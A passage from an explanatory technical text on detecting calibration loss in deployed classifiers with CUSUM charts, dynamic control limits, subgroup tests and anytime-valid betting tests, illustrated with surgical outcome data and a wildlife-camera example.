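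Machine learning researchers know the same procedure as the Page–Hinkley test. They usually compare each new value with the average of all values so far, so a slow deterioration becomes part of the baseline. A calibration chart avoids this because it calculates the expected number of events from the predictions.

### Surgeons with different patients

Page's chart assumes that all items are alike while quality is good. Because patients differ, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) adapted it in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. They had records of 6,994 heart operations performed at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, and 461 of the patients died within 30 days of surgery. They used the first two years of records to estimate each patient's preoperative risk of death, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

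One chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. If a patient with a 2.5% risk dies, the total rises by 0.67, and if the patient survives, it falls by 0.024. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. The death of a low-risk patient counts for more because it is less likely if the surgery is as good as before. A second chart was designed to detect a halving of the odds. With limits of 4.5 for the first chart and −4 for the second, each would raise a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years at that centre.

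The adjustment changed the conclusions about individual surgeons. The trainees lost 2.5% of their patients, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that they were doing better than their colleagues. But the trainees operated on the easier cases, and experienced surgeons took over when an operation went badly. The risk-adjusted chart did not signal. For one experienced surgeon, an unadjusted chart signalled an excess of deaths in late 1994, and that signal also disappeared after adjustment. Wardens need the same kind of adjustment to compare cameras, because a camera beside a road photographs more vehicles than one in a forest.

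A simpler risk-adjusted chart adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths, so a patient with risk $p$ adds $1-p$ if they die and subtracts $p$ if they survive. Steiner and colleagues compared this chart with their own, setting both to one false alarm per 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, their chart signaled after an average of 215 patients, and the simpler one after 485.

### Choosing what to look for

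In Steiner's chart, every patient's odds of death change by the same factor, which is the shift parameter $\delta$ of the LLO function. Franck and colleagues add the scale parameter $\gamma$, which lets the chart detect probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. They prove that their chart reduces to Steiner's when $\gamma = 1$ and each time point has one case. Their chart also accepts several cases per time point, such as images from several cameras.

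The analyst first chooses the miscalibration to detect, by fixing two values called $\delta_a$ and $\gamma_a$ (the subscript stands for "alternative"). These should describe the smallest departure that matters in practice. The LLO function turns each predicted probability into an alternative probability, which would be correct if that miscalibration had occurred. Franck and colleagues use four standard charts:

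| Chart | Values | A prediction of 0.1 becomes | A prediction of 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up | $\delta_a = 2,\ \gamma_a = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Shift down | $\delta_a = 1/2,\ \gamma_a = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Scale up | $\delta_a = 1,\ \gamma_a = 2$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Scale down | $\delta_a = 1,\ \gamma_a = 1/2$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The scale-down chart looks for overconfidence, the usual fault on new subtypes.

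### One update

Let $p$ be the recalibrated probability for an image and $g$ the alternative probability. Once someone has determined what the image shows, the chart compares how probable each of the two made that outcome. The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$W_t = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{g}{p} & \text{if the image shows a vehicle,} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-g}{1-p} & \text{if it shows an animal.} \end{cases}$$

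If several images arrive at the same time point, $W_t$ is the sum of their scores. The CUSUM statistic then follows Page's rule, starting from $S_0 = 0$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

For an image with $p = 0.9$, the odds are 9. The scale-down chart uses $\gamma_a = 1/2$, so it takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3, or a probability of 0.75. If the image shows a vehicle, the score is log(0.75/0.9) = −0.182. If it shows an animal, the score is log(0.25/0.1) = +0.916, which slightly more than offsets five vehicles at the same probability.

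Suppose the statistic is at zero and four images arrive. The first is a vehicle, and the classifier gave "vehicle" a probability of 0.9. This would take the statistic to −0.182, but it cannot fall below zero, so it stays at zero. The second is an animal for which the classifier also gave "vehicle" a probability of 0.9, and it raises the statistic to 0.916. The third is a vehicle at 0.8, which lowers the statistic to 0.734. The fourth is a vehicle at only 0.1. This is as surprising as the animal at 0.9, so it also adds 0.916, and the statistic rises to 1.650.

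The size of the steps depends strongly on the prediction:

| Predicted probability | Alternative | Score for a vehicle | Score for an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.086 | +0.117 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | −0.182 | +0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.182 | +0.916 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.086 | +2.212 |

A confident error changes the scale-down chart's statistic a lot. Images with predicted probabilities near 0.5 barely change it, because changing the scale leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

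### Why the statistic climbs after a change

If predictions of 0.9 are calibrated, their mean score is 0.9 × (−0.182) + 0.1 × 0.916 = −0.072. If only 75% of the images given that prediction show vehicles, the mean score is 0.75 × (−0.182) + 0.25 × 0.916 = +0.092. The statistic therefore hovers near zero before the change and tends to rise after it.

This holds for any $\delta_a$ and $\gamma_a$ that alter the predictions. Xie and colleagues explain that the mean of such a log-likelihood ratio is always negative if the original probabilities are right and positive if the alternative ones are. The size of the mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions.

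For event rates between 0.75 and 0.9, the mean score is positive below about 0.834 and negative above it. So if 87% of the images given 0.9 showed vehicles, the statistic would still tend to fall, and the chart would signal only if, by chance, unusually many images in some stretch had no vehicle. An analyst who wants to detect such a small loss of calibration needs a $\gamma_a$ closer to 1.

The mean score also determines how much longer detection takes when false alarms are made rarer. Xie and colleagues' results imply that, when false alarms are already rare, the average delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. If every prediction is 0.9 and the true rate drops to 0.75, making false alarms ten times rarer adds log(10)/0.092, or about 25 images, to the delay.

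In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no monitor with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios. His result explains why Steiner's scores did so much better than observed minus expected deaths. It assumes independent observations, a fixed control limit, and known distributions before and after the change. The wardens do not know in advance how a new subtype will change the event rates, so the result gives them a reason to use log-likelihood ratio scores but does not guarantee that their chart will be the fastest.

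### Why a fixed limit does not work well

Steiner and colleagues used the same control limit for every patient. This is a problem if the mix of predictions changes, because the false alarm rate changes with it. Suppose the wardens set a limit of 1.8 on the scale-down chart and all predictions are calibrated. If every prediction were 0.9, a false alarm would come every 72 images on average. If every prediction were 0.6, the average would be more than 600 images, and at 0.5 the statistic would never move.

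Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, studied the effect of patient mix on Steiner's chart in more than 100,000 scenarios based on the heart surgery data. In some of them, a change of mix alone almost doubled the expected number of false alarms. The mix of inputs to a classifier can also change. At dusk, for example, the reserve's classifier might give fewer extreme probabilities and still be calibrated.

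The solution is a dynamic control limit, recalculated at every time point for the predictions that actually arrived. Zhang and William Woodall, who is also an author of the calibration chart, developed such limits for Steiner's chart in *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015). These limits require no assumptions about the distribution of patients' risks.

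### Calculating a dynamic limit

The analyst chooses $\alpha$, the chance of a false alarm at each time point if there has been none before. The chart of Franck and colleagues then repeats four steps at every time point:

1. Simulate the outcomes of the new images 5,000 times, on the assumption that their predictions are calibrated. An image given 0.9 counts as a vehicle in about 90% of the simulations.
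2. Calculate the score for each simulation and add it to an earlier simulated total, setting negative results to zero. At the first time point the earlier total is zero. Afterwards, draw it at random from the totals that did not exceed the previous limit.
3. Set the new limit so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the new totals lie above it.
4. Raise an alarm if the real statistic $S_t$ is above the limit. If it isn't, drop the simulated totals above the limit and continue.

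Dropping those totals keeps the comparison fair. The real chart has had no alarm so far, so the analyst should compare it with calibrated streams that have also had none. The chance of a false alarm then stays near $\alpha$ at every time point, and the average run length is about $1/\alpha$.

The simulation uses the predictions but not the real outcomes, so the wardens' computer can calculate the limit as soon as an image arrives, even if nobody looks at the photograph until a week later. For the same reason, the limit adjusts to a change in the predictions, such as fewer extreme ones, without hiding a loss of calibration. If more of the images given 0.9 turn out to show animals, only $S_t$ changes.

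The false alarm rate cannot match $\alpha$ exactly. Suppose $\alpha = 0.005$ and the first image has a prediction of 0.9. After this image, the statistic can only be 0 or 0.916, and with a calibrated classifier it is 0.916 in 10% of cases. Alarms at 0.916 would be far too frequent, so the limit is set to 0.916, which the statistic cannot exceed at the first image, and no alarm is possible there. Early false alarms are therefore rarer than intended.

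A small $\alpha$ also requires many simulations. With 5,000 simulated totals and $\alpha = 0.005$, about 25 lie above the limit, which is enough to estimate it reasonably well. In their study with real images, Franck and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.00001$ and simulated 100,000 totals, which leaves about one above the limit at each time point. A limit that depends on a single extreme value is imprecise, so an analyst who needs alarms this rare would do better with several million simulations.

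### What the limit takes for granted

The simulated outcomes are independent of one another given the predictions, but real outcomes may not be. If a camera takes three photographs of the same deer, the classifier can make the same mistake on all three. At a prediction of 0.9, this would add 2.7 to the statistic instead of 0.9, while in the simulations three such mistakes would occur together with a probability of only 1 in 1,000. The wardens could avoid many false alarms by counting each burst of photographs as one case.

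The simulations also treat the recalibrated probabilities as exactly right at the start, but in practice the analyst estimates the recalibration from a limited number of images. If the true rate at a prediction of 0.9 were 0.88 from the beginning, the fixed limit of 1.8 in the earlier example would give an alarm every 50 images instead of every 72. Zhang found that errors in the initial risk estimates affect dynamic limits too, though less than fixed ones. The size of the effect depends mainly on the desired average run length, the amount of initial data and how common the event is.

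### The simulation study

Franck and colleagues tested the chart on artificial data, where they knew whether the predictions were calibrated. They drew the predictions uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which should give an average run length of 200 time points. For each setting, they generated one sequence of predictions and calculated its limits, then drew outcomes for that sequence 10,000 times. Each time point had either a fixed or a random number of images, with an average between one and four.

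The table gives the average number of time points until an alarm. In the first two rows the predictions are calibrated, so all alarms are false. In the other rows they are miscalibrated from the first time point.

| True state and chart | 1 image | 2 on average | 3 images | 4 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, shift-up chart | 234 | 209 | 212 | 210 |
| Calibrated, scale-up chart | 225 | 208 | 207 | 205 |
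| Odds doubled, shift-up chart | 37 | 31 | 20 | 23 |
| Odds halved, shift-down chart | 38 | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Predictions not extreme enough, scale-up chart | 43 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Predictions too extreme, scale-down chart | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

The false alarm rate is close to the intended one. The average time to a false alarm is slightly above the intended 200 time points, and the excess is largest with one image per time point, where the statistic has the fewest possible values. In that setting, a tenth of the false alarms came within about the first 40 time points, compared with 21 in theory. The study did not check false alarm rates for the two charts that look for a downward change, but their limits work the same way.

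Miscalibration brought the average down to between 14 and 43 time points. With one image at a time and predictions that were too extreme, half of the alarms came within 21 images, but a tenth took 57 or more.

More images per time point shortened the delay in time points but not in images. With three images per time point, the chart took 16 time points, or about 49 images, to detect predictions that were too extreme, compared with 28 images when they arrived one at a time. However, $\alpha$ applies to each time point, so the chart with three images per time point raised a false alarm only once in more than 600 images. The wardens should choose $\alpha$ according to how many images they expect at each time point.

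All 10,000 runs in a setting share one sequence of predictions, which makes small differences in the table unreliable. When the odds doubled and time points had four images on average, the 10th percentile and the median of the run length were both 19, so at least 40% of the runs ended at exactly the 19th time point, presumably because of a peculiarity of that sequence. Averaging over many sequences would have removed such effects, but Franck and colleagues found that computing the limits that often took too much computation.

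### When the chart looks for the wrong change

In every miscalibrated setting, the chart was set to detect exactly the miscalibration that had occurred. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate a mismatch. The delays of 14 to 43 time points are therefore what a well-informed analyst could achieve, and the wardens should expect longer ones.

A chart designed for one kind of miscalibration can fail to detect another. Suppose half of the predictions are 0.9 and half are 0.1, and the true odds of a vehicle double everywhere. The shift-up chart has a mean score of +0.023 and will climb. On the scale-down chart, the extra vehicles make predictions of 0.1 raise the chart on average, but predictions of 0.9 lower it by more. Its mean score is −0.054, so it would signal only by chance.

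Franck and colleagues suggest running all four charts together when the kind of miscalibration is unknown, which reduces this risk. But four charts produce up to about four times as many false alarms as one. To keep the overall rate at 0.005, the analyst could give each chart an $\alpha$ of 0.00125, though detection would then be somewhat slower.

An older chart, proposed by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, does not need the size or direction of the change in advance. This CUSUM with dynamic limits can work from predictions and outcomes alone, although Franck and colleagues write that they know of no competing method that monitors calibration without access to the model. It uses the cases seen so far to fit a small statistical model, such as a logistic regression, of how outcomes relate to predictions. For each new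 outcome, it then calculates the direction, if any, in which the model's estimates would have to move to fit that outcome better. If the direction keeps being the same, the relationship has changed.

This chart estimates the initial relationship, so it does not require perfect calibration at the start, and its limits allow for uncertainty in that estimate. It detects a change in calibration, whereas the chart of Franck and colleagues detects a departure from perfect calibration. A classifier that was badly calibrated from the first day and stayed that way should therefore not set off the chart of Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also control false alarms differently, by limiting the chance of any false alarm during a fixed-length monitoring period. Their proofs assume that the small statistical model has the right form and that there are many cases.

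They designed the chart for hospitals, where a prediction can change its own outcome. If a model warns that a patient is at high risk, doctors may treat the patient and prevent the event, which makes the prediction look too high. Feng and colleagues show that one can monitor only the untreated patients if, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment, or if the bias from selecting untreated patients stays constant over time. The wardens don't have this problem because sending a ranger doesn't change what is in the photograph.

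Feng and colleagues applied their chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for the version of the model they left unchanged, while the version they retrained continually stayed well calibrated.

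## How fast the chart notices a new subtype, and when it does not

Franck and colleagues' chart raised an alarm at the 33rd image after birds and planes appeared, but the experiment made detection easy. The same chart can need hundreds or thousands of images when new subtypes are rarer or their errors partly cancel.

### The CIFAR-10 case study

Franck and colleagues set up two scenarios. In the first, the training and recalibration data contained all ten subtypes of CIFAR-10, and the chart monitored 7,500 images, one at a time, without raising an alarm. In the second, they removed birds and planes from both datasets, which left 40,000 training images. The first 3,500 monitored images showed only the other eight subtypes, and the chart raised no alarm. From image 3,501, birds and planes made up half the stream, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533.

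Both scenarios used the scale-down chart with $\alpha = 0.00001$, or about one false alarm per 100,000 images. The chance of a false alarm within 33 images is 0.03%, so the signal in the second scenario was almost certainly not a false alarm. The lack of alarms in the first scenario is weaker evidence, because even a chart with ten times the intended false alarm rate would raise no alarm in 7,500 images 47% of the time.

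In another version of the paper, the stream switches entirely from known subtypes to new ones, birds and planes, after 8,000 images, and the chart signals at image 8,047. That delay of 47 images is longer than the 33 it took when new subtypes made up half the stream, although the alarm should come sooner when they make up all of it. Each delay comes from a single run, so neither is a reliable estimate of the average.

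The paper is also inconsistent about which images Franck and colleagues used for recalibration. They write in the Discussion that they fitted the recalibration on the monitored images, to make sure the chart started out calibrated. But the version with 7,500 monitored images leaves 2,500 of the 10,000 test images unmonitored, which suggests a separate recalibration set. If the Discussion is right, the quiet periods are partly a result of the design. The alarm is less affected, because recalibration excluded birds and planes either way.

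Franck and colleagues then ran all four standard charts on the second scenario. Only the shift-up and scale-down charts signalled. The scale-down signal fits the usual overconfidence on new subtypes, but the shift-up signal needs a further explanation. Suppose an overconfident network predicts 0.9 for half of the objects and 0.1 for the other half, when the true rates are 0.75 and 0.25. The shift-up chart's mean score is then −0.022, so the chart would tend to stay low. Its signal suggests that there were more vehicles than predicted, probably because the network mistook planes for animals more often than it mistook birds for vehicles.

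The study covers one dataset and one abrupt change, after which new subtypes made up at least half of the stream. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that in practice new subtypes may appear only intermittently, and that the chart may then take longer to detect them.

### How common the new subtype must be

At a prediction of 0.9, the scale-down chart tends to rise only if the event rate is below about 0.834. Suppose every image has that prediction and 40% of the new images show vehicles. The overall event rate is then $0.9 - 0.5w$, where $w$ is the share of new images, so the chart tends to rise only if $w$ exceeds about 13%.

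This break-even share depends on how wrong the probabilities are for the new subtypes. If none of the new images showed vehicles, the share would be 7%. If 70% did, it would be 33%, and if 84% did, even a stream of only new images would not reach break-even.

The table gives the calculated average delay for different shares, using a fixed control limit. In the last two columns, the limit allows one false alarm per 10,000 or per 100,000 images.

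| Share of new images | Event rate | Mean score | Images until alarm (1 false alarm per 10,000) | Images until alarm (1 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | −0.072 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 0.875 | −0.045 | 1,600 | 6,600 |
| 10% | 0.85 | −0.018 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.80 | +0.037 | 120 | 180 |
| 30% | 0.75 | +0.092 | 61 | 86 |
| 50% | 0.65 | +0.202 | 30 | 42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | +0.477 | 14 | 18 |

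The chart still has some use below the break-even share. At a share of 10%, it signals far sooner than it would by chance. But stricter limits delay the signal much more as the share falls. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 60 images to the delay at a share of 20%, but about 5,000 at 5%.

Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, studied CUSUMs designed for the wrong change. They proved that the guarantee against false alarms still holds, because it depends only on the data before the change. If the mean score after the change is negative, the average delay is very long, as *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) states. Wu and Yang concluded that it is infinite, but their proof treats each possible starting point separately. The actual chart starts again from zero after every reset, and eventually one of these runs reaches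 the limit.

### Milder alternatives

Setting $\gamma_a$ to 0.78 instead of 0.5 lowers the break-even share in the example from 13% to 5%. With one false alarm per 10,000 images, the average delay changes as follows:

| Share of new images | Delay with $\gamma_a = 0.5$ | Delay with $\gamma_a = 0.78$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,600 | 900 |
| 10% | 460 | 310 |
| 20% | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 30 | 43 |
| 100% | 14 | 21 |

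The milder chart seems the better default for the reserve. It needs hundreds fewer images when the new subtype is rare and about ten more when the subtype is common.

Other methods avoid choosing a single alternative. Xie and colleagues describe one CUSUM that uses whichever alternative fits the data best and another that takes a weighted average over many alternatives. In general, neither can be updated from its previous value alone, so computation grows as images accumulate. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation, in which the chart estimates the alternative from past observations and uses the estimate to score the next one.

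Estimating the rates can work better than guessing them. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested a CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes with the rates before and after the change both set 0.1 too high. The CUSUM did substantially worse than a method that needed neither rate in advance. For the wardens, an error of that size in the starting rate would mean the recalibration was already poor.

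### Slow and passing arrivals

Suppose a new subtype spreads slowly, with its share at a score of 0.9 rising steadily from 0 to 30% over 1,000 images. It passes the break-even share at about image 440. The mean score alone would then take roughly 270 more images to bring the statistic from zero to the limit for one false alarm per 10,000 images. Chance fluctuations would often cause an earlier alarm, but the chart detects an abrupt jump to 30% after only 61 images on average. Anyone who reports a delay for a gradual change also has to say whether they count from the first image of the new subtype or from the point at which the loss of calibration matters.

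Birds may also pass through and leave. If a flock raises the share of images showing the new subtype to 50% for 15 images, the statistic rises by about 3.0 on average, which is about half of the 6.2 needed for an alarm. About 42 images of known subtypes then bring it back to zero. If a flock visits once every 100 images, the statistic will often be near zero again when it returns, so each visit is a separate chance of detection.

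For such changes, the average delay can be the wrong measure. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, give the example of a threat that must be detected before it strikes, so that a later alarm counts as a miss. They propose maximising the probability of detection within a set time, while limiting the probability of a false alarm in any window of a given length, given no earlier alarm. If that limit is 1% for any 100 images, the average run length must be at least 9,901 images. But a monitor can have a long average run length and still produce many false alarms in some period.

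Sokolov and colleagues compare the ordinary CUSUM with a CUSUM that uses only recent observations and with a moving sum of fixed length. All three derive from maximum likelihood, under different assumptions about how long the change lasts. If the wardens know roughly how long a flock stays, a moving sum of that length may suit them better than a CUSUM.

### Running several charts on the same images

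If the wardens run all four standard charts and give each a quarter of the allowed false alarm rate, each chart's limit rises by about log(4) = 1.39. At a mean score of 0.092, this adds about 15 images to the delay, a modest increase given that the wardens don't have to guess the direction of the change.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine charts differently. They undo the logarithm in each chart's statistic, average the results, and raise an alarm when the average reaches, say, 10,000. They prove that the average run length is then at least 10,000 images, however strongly the charts depend on one another. If only one of four charts rises, it must rise by the same extra 1.39 as before to trigger the alarm. If two rise together, as in the case study, both increase the average, so the alarm can come sooner.

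The guarantee also slows detection. For a single chart, it requires a limit of log(10,000) = 9.2, whereas the example with predictions of 0.9 needs only 6.2 for the same average run length. At a mean score of 0.092, the higher limit delays the alarm by about 33 images. Simulated limits avoid most of this delay, and an analyst can also simulate limits for several charts together.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses joint limits of this kind to monitor safety classifiers with four CUSUM-style counters that share one alarm. The method sets the limits by estimating normal behaviour from the first 2,000 items and generating 4,000 artificial streams of 19,000 items each. The test streams contain a new family of inputs whose rate rises linearly to 30%, which is more realistic than an abrupt jump. But the 90 test readings are random variations of one composed stream, so they provide less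 evidence than 90 independent deployments would.

### Errors that cancel

No choice of $\delta_a$ and $\gamma_a$ helps the chart detect a new subtype if errors cancel among images with the same predicted probability. For example, errors cancel when the classifier assigns a vehicle probability of 0.9 to nine planes for every bird. Strictly speaking, the chart should not signal in this case, because the stream is still calibrated, even though the predictions for the birds are badly wrong.

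Differences of this kind are common even without new subtypes. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measured how much the true probability varies among cases with the same predicted probability, a quantity called the grouping loss. This variation remained substantial after recalibration in both image and language models. For the ConvNeXt network, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss.

Errors at different predicted probabilities can also cancel in a chart's total, but grouping cases by predicted probability separates them. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) divides patients into ten fixed groups by predicted risk and compares observed with expected events in each, so an excess in one group does not offset a shortage in another. In simulations, the test detected overconfidence equivalent to $\gamma = 0.8$ in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients, with a false alarm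 rate close to the intended 5%. It does not need a specified alternative hypothesis, but it uses all the data since its last restart. The paper recommends restarting it every month or quarter, so a change late in one period may go undetected until the next.

### Separate charts for parts of the stream

A single chart is slow to detect a loss of calibration confined to a small part of the stream. Suppose the classifier predicts 0.9 for a tenth of the images and 0.1 for the rest. A new subtype lowers the event rate among the images predicted at 0.9 to 0.75, while the predictions of 0.1 remain calibrated. With one false alarm per 10,000 images, a single scale-down chart takes about 3,100 images to signal, because the calibrated images keep lowering its statistic. A separate chart for the images predicted at 0.9 signals after 61 of them, or about 610 images of the whole stream.

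The two charts can use the same limit as the single one. Each image goes to only one chart, so the total number of false alarms per image hardly changes. Detection is slower when the damage is spread evenly, because each chart receives only part of the evidence. With two equal groups, the delay can be up to twice as long. A chart for 1% of the stream would need about 6,100 images from the whole stream to collect the same 61 cases.

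The simplest split is by predicted class. One chart covers images the classifier labels as vehicles, and its event rate falls when birds are mistaken for vehicles. The other covers images labeled as animals, and its event rate rises when planes are mistaken for animals. This split separates errors in opposite directions without access to the images, but it cannot separate planes from birds when both receive a score of 0.9.

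That requires groups based on the images themselves. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) sorts inputs into clusters and sends each classification error to its cluster's detector, which accumulates evidence across batches. The wardens could do the same with clusters of similar photographs. However, planes and birds might end up in the same cluster because both often appear against the sky, and then their errors could still cancel out.

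*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) simulated monitoring with patient groups chosen in advance. The simulation changed patients' risks by 10 or 20 percentage points for everyone, for a known subgroup of 40%, or for a different subgroup of 35% that had not been specified for monitoring. The monitor tracked all patients, the known subgroup, and patients outside it. Of the methods that allowed for the effect of predictions on treatment, the one that checked for overconfident risk predictions in each group was consistently the most powerful. Its advantage tended to be greatest when the change was small or affected fewer patients. The power of subgroup monitoring depends on how much the chosen groups overlap with the affected one, and groups chosen in advance may overlap little with a new subtype.

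With hundreds of cameras or clusters, a few false alarms at any time may be acceptable. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, control the expected proportion of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. Their charts keep running after an alarm and have an upper boundary, so they can come down again when the problem ends. This would suit the passing flock, since the wardens could also see when it had left.

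### Searching for an unknown subgroup

A model is strongly calibrated if its probabilities are right for every possible subgroup. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test for this that does not require a list of subgroups. It works on a fixed set of labelled cases:

1. Use part of the data to train several models that predict the classifier's residual, which is the outcome minus the predicted probability.
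2. Apply these models to the remaining cases and order them from the largest predicted residual to the smallest.
3. Add up the actual residuals in that order, weighted by the predicted ones. If there is a badly calibrated subgroup and the models have found it, the sum rises steeply at first and then levels off or falls.
4. Compare the highest point with results from simulated outcomes in which the classifier is calibrated to within a chosen tolerance.

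This is also a CUSUM, but it orders cases by suspected error instead of time. In the simulations, tests that ordered or grouped cases only by predicted probability had the least power.

Feng and colleagues also applied their test to a model that predicts death within one year, trained on records of 250,000 patients at a San Francisco hospital. With at most 8,000 further patients, the test detected underestimated risks in every repetition, more than five times as often as the other methods. The affected patients were under 60 and had predicted risks above 40%, so a chart that averaged over all patients could easily have failed to show the error.

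*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that comparable methods usually need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. The wardens could run Feng and colleagues' test on each month's labelled images, with a stricter threshold to allow for repeated testing. Unlike the calibration chart, the test needs variables that describe each image, such as the camera, the hour or features from a neural network.

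Searching every subgroup also risks alarms about differences too small to matter. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, require the user to set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum loss of performance in advance. In their example, a model's overall accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another, a small difference that could hide a harmful loss in one group of patients. A minimum size of 5% would keep the number of alarms manageable, but the test would not be designed to find a new subtype that makes up 1% of the images.

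Gradual damage within a small subgroup is hard to detect because the change arrives slowly and the subgroup has few labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists detecting it from limited data as an open problem and suggests choosing the most informative cases to label.

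## Tests that can be checked at any time

A test designed for a fixed number of cases becomes likely to raise a false alarm when someone keeps repeating it. Suppose the wardens test each month's labelled images against the predictions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year and 95% after five years.

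Pooling all images since the start at every check slows this increase but doesn't stop it. The chance is still about 19% after ten checks and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue. The gap between the observed and expected numbers of vehicles typically grows with the square root of the number of images, but in an endless stream it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that square root.

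*Who Drifted* (2026) examined systems in which a language model judges another system's output. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and on 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking raised one on 3%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried giving the $i$-th check a share proportional to $1/i^2$. If the total is 5%, the first check gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The total never exceeds 5%, but this correction requires more evidence than necessary because it ignores the overlap between the checks. In their simulations, a bound designed for continuous checking was tighter.

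### How often, or whether ever

A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur. With the $\alpha$ of 0.00001 that Franck and colleagues chose for their images, a false alarm occurs once per 100,000 images on average. The chance of at least one false alarm reaches 5% after about 5,100 images and 63% after 100,000, and it approaches 100% as the chart keeps running.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs. If the limit is 5%, the wardens can check after every image for as long as the classifier is in use, and the chance of any false alarm in all that time is at most 5%.

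This stronger guarantee means that late changes take longer to detect. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst average delay has no upper limit. By contrast, a CUSUM chart takes about as long to detect a change after a million images as after a thousand.

The better choice depends on how people respond to an alarm. If a warden looks through fifty photographs, one false alarm per 100,000 images does little harm. If the response is to withdraw the classifier, it may be worth accepting a longer delay to limit the chance of ever withdrawing it by mistake.

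### A bet against the classifier

Anytime-valid tests are easiest to understand as bets. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the version for yes-or-no outcomes. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 euro and bets that the true probability of a vehicle is $q$ instead of the predicted $p$. Each image multiplies the gambler's money by

$$\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if it shows a vehicle,} \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it shows an animal.}$$

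With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.75$, a vehicle multiplies the gambler's money by 0.833 and an animal multiplies it by 2.5. If the true probability of a vehicle is 0.9, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1, so the game is fair. Suppose six images with this prediction show a vehicle, an animal, a vehicle and then three animals. A gambler who starts with 1 euro has 0.83, 2.08, 1.74, 4.34, 10.9 and 27.1 euros after the successive images.

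Ville's inequality states that in a fair game starting with 1 euro, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If a gambler who stops at 20 euros had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the gambler would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 euro on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. The wardens can therefore raise an alarm at 20 euros and keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. For a general limit $\alpha$ on that chance, the threshold is $1/\alpha$ euros.

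The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, no matter when one stops. Here the hypothesis is that the predictions are calibrated. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) outlines an e-process monitor for a deployed binary classifier. Operators can check the monitor after each prediction, at the end of a shift, or whenever an outside event makes them suspicious, without increasing the false alarm rate.

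The calibration CUSUM chart uses the logarithms of these factors as its scores, so the two methods share a weakness. With $q = 0.75$, the gambler's money tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 0.834.

A gambler can avoid this by learning from earlier outcomes. The bet remains fair as long as the gambler chooses $q$ before seeing the next outcome. Henzi and colleagues estimate $q$ with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the predicted probability rises. They developed their test for fixed datasets, as an alternative to the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected numbers of events in bins. On one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the older test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 depending on the choice of bins. But in a standard simulation, the practical version of the new test detected miscalibration less often than the older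 one.

The guarantee doesn't require independent images, but each predicted probability must be correct given everything that came before. Bursts of photographs violate both this condition and the CUSUM chart's assumption of independence.

### When the change comes late

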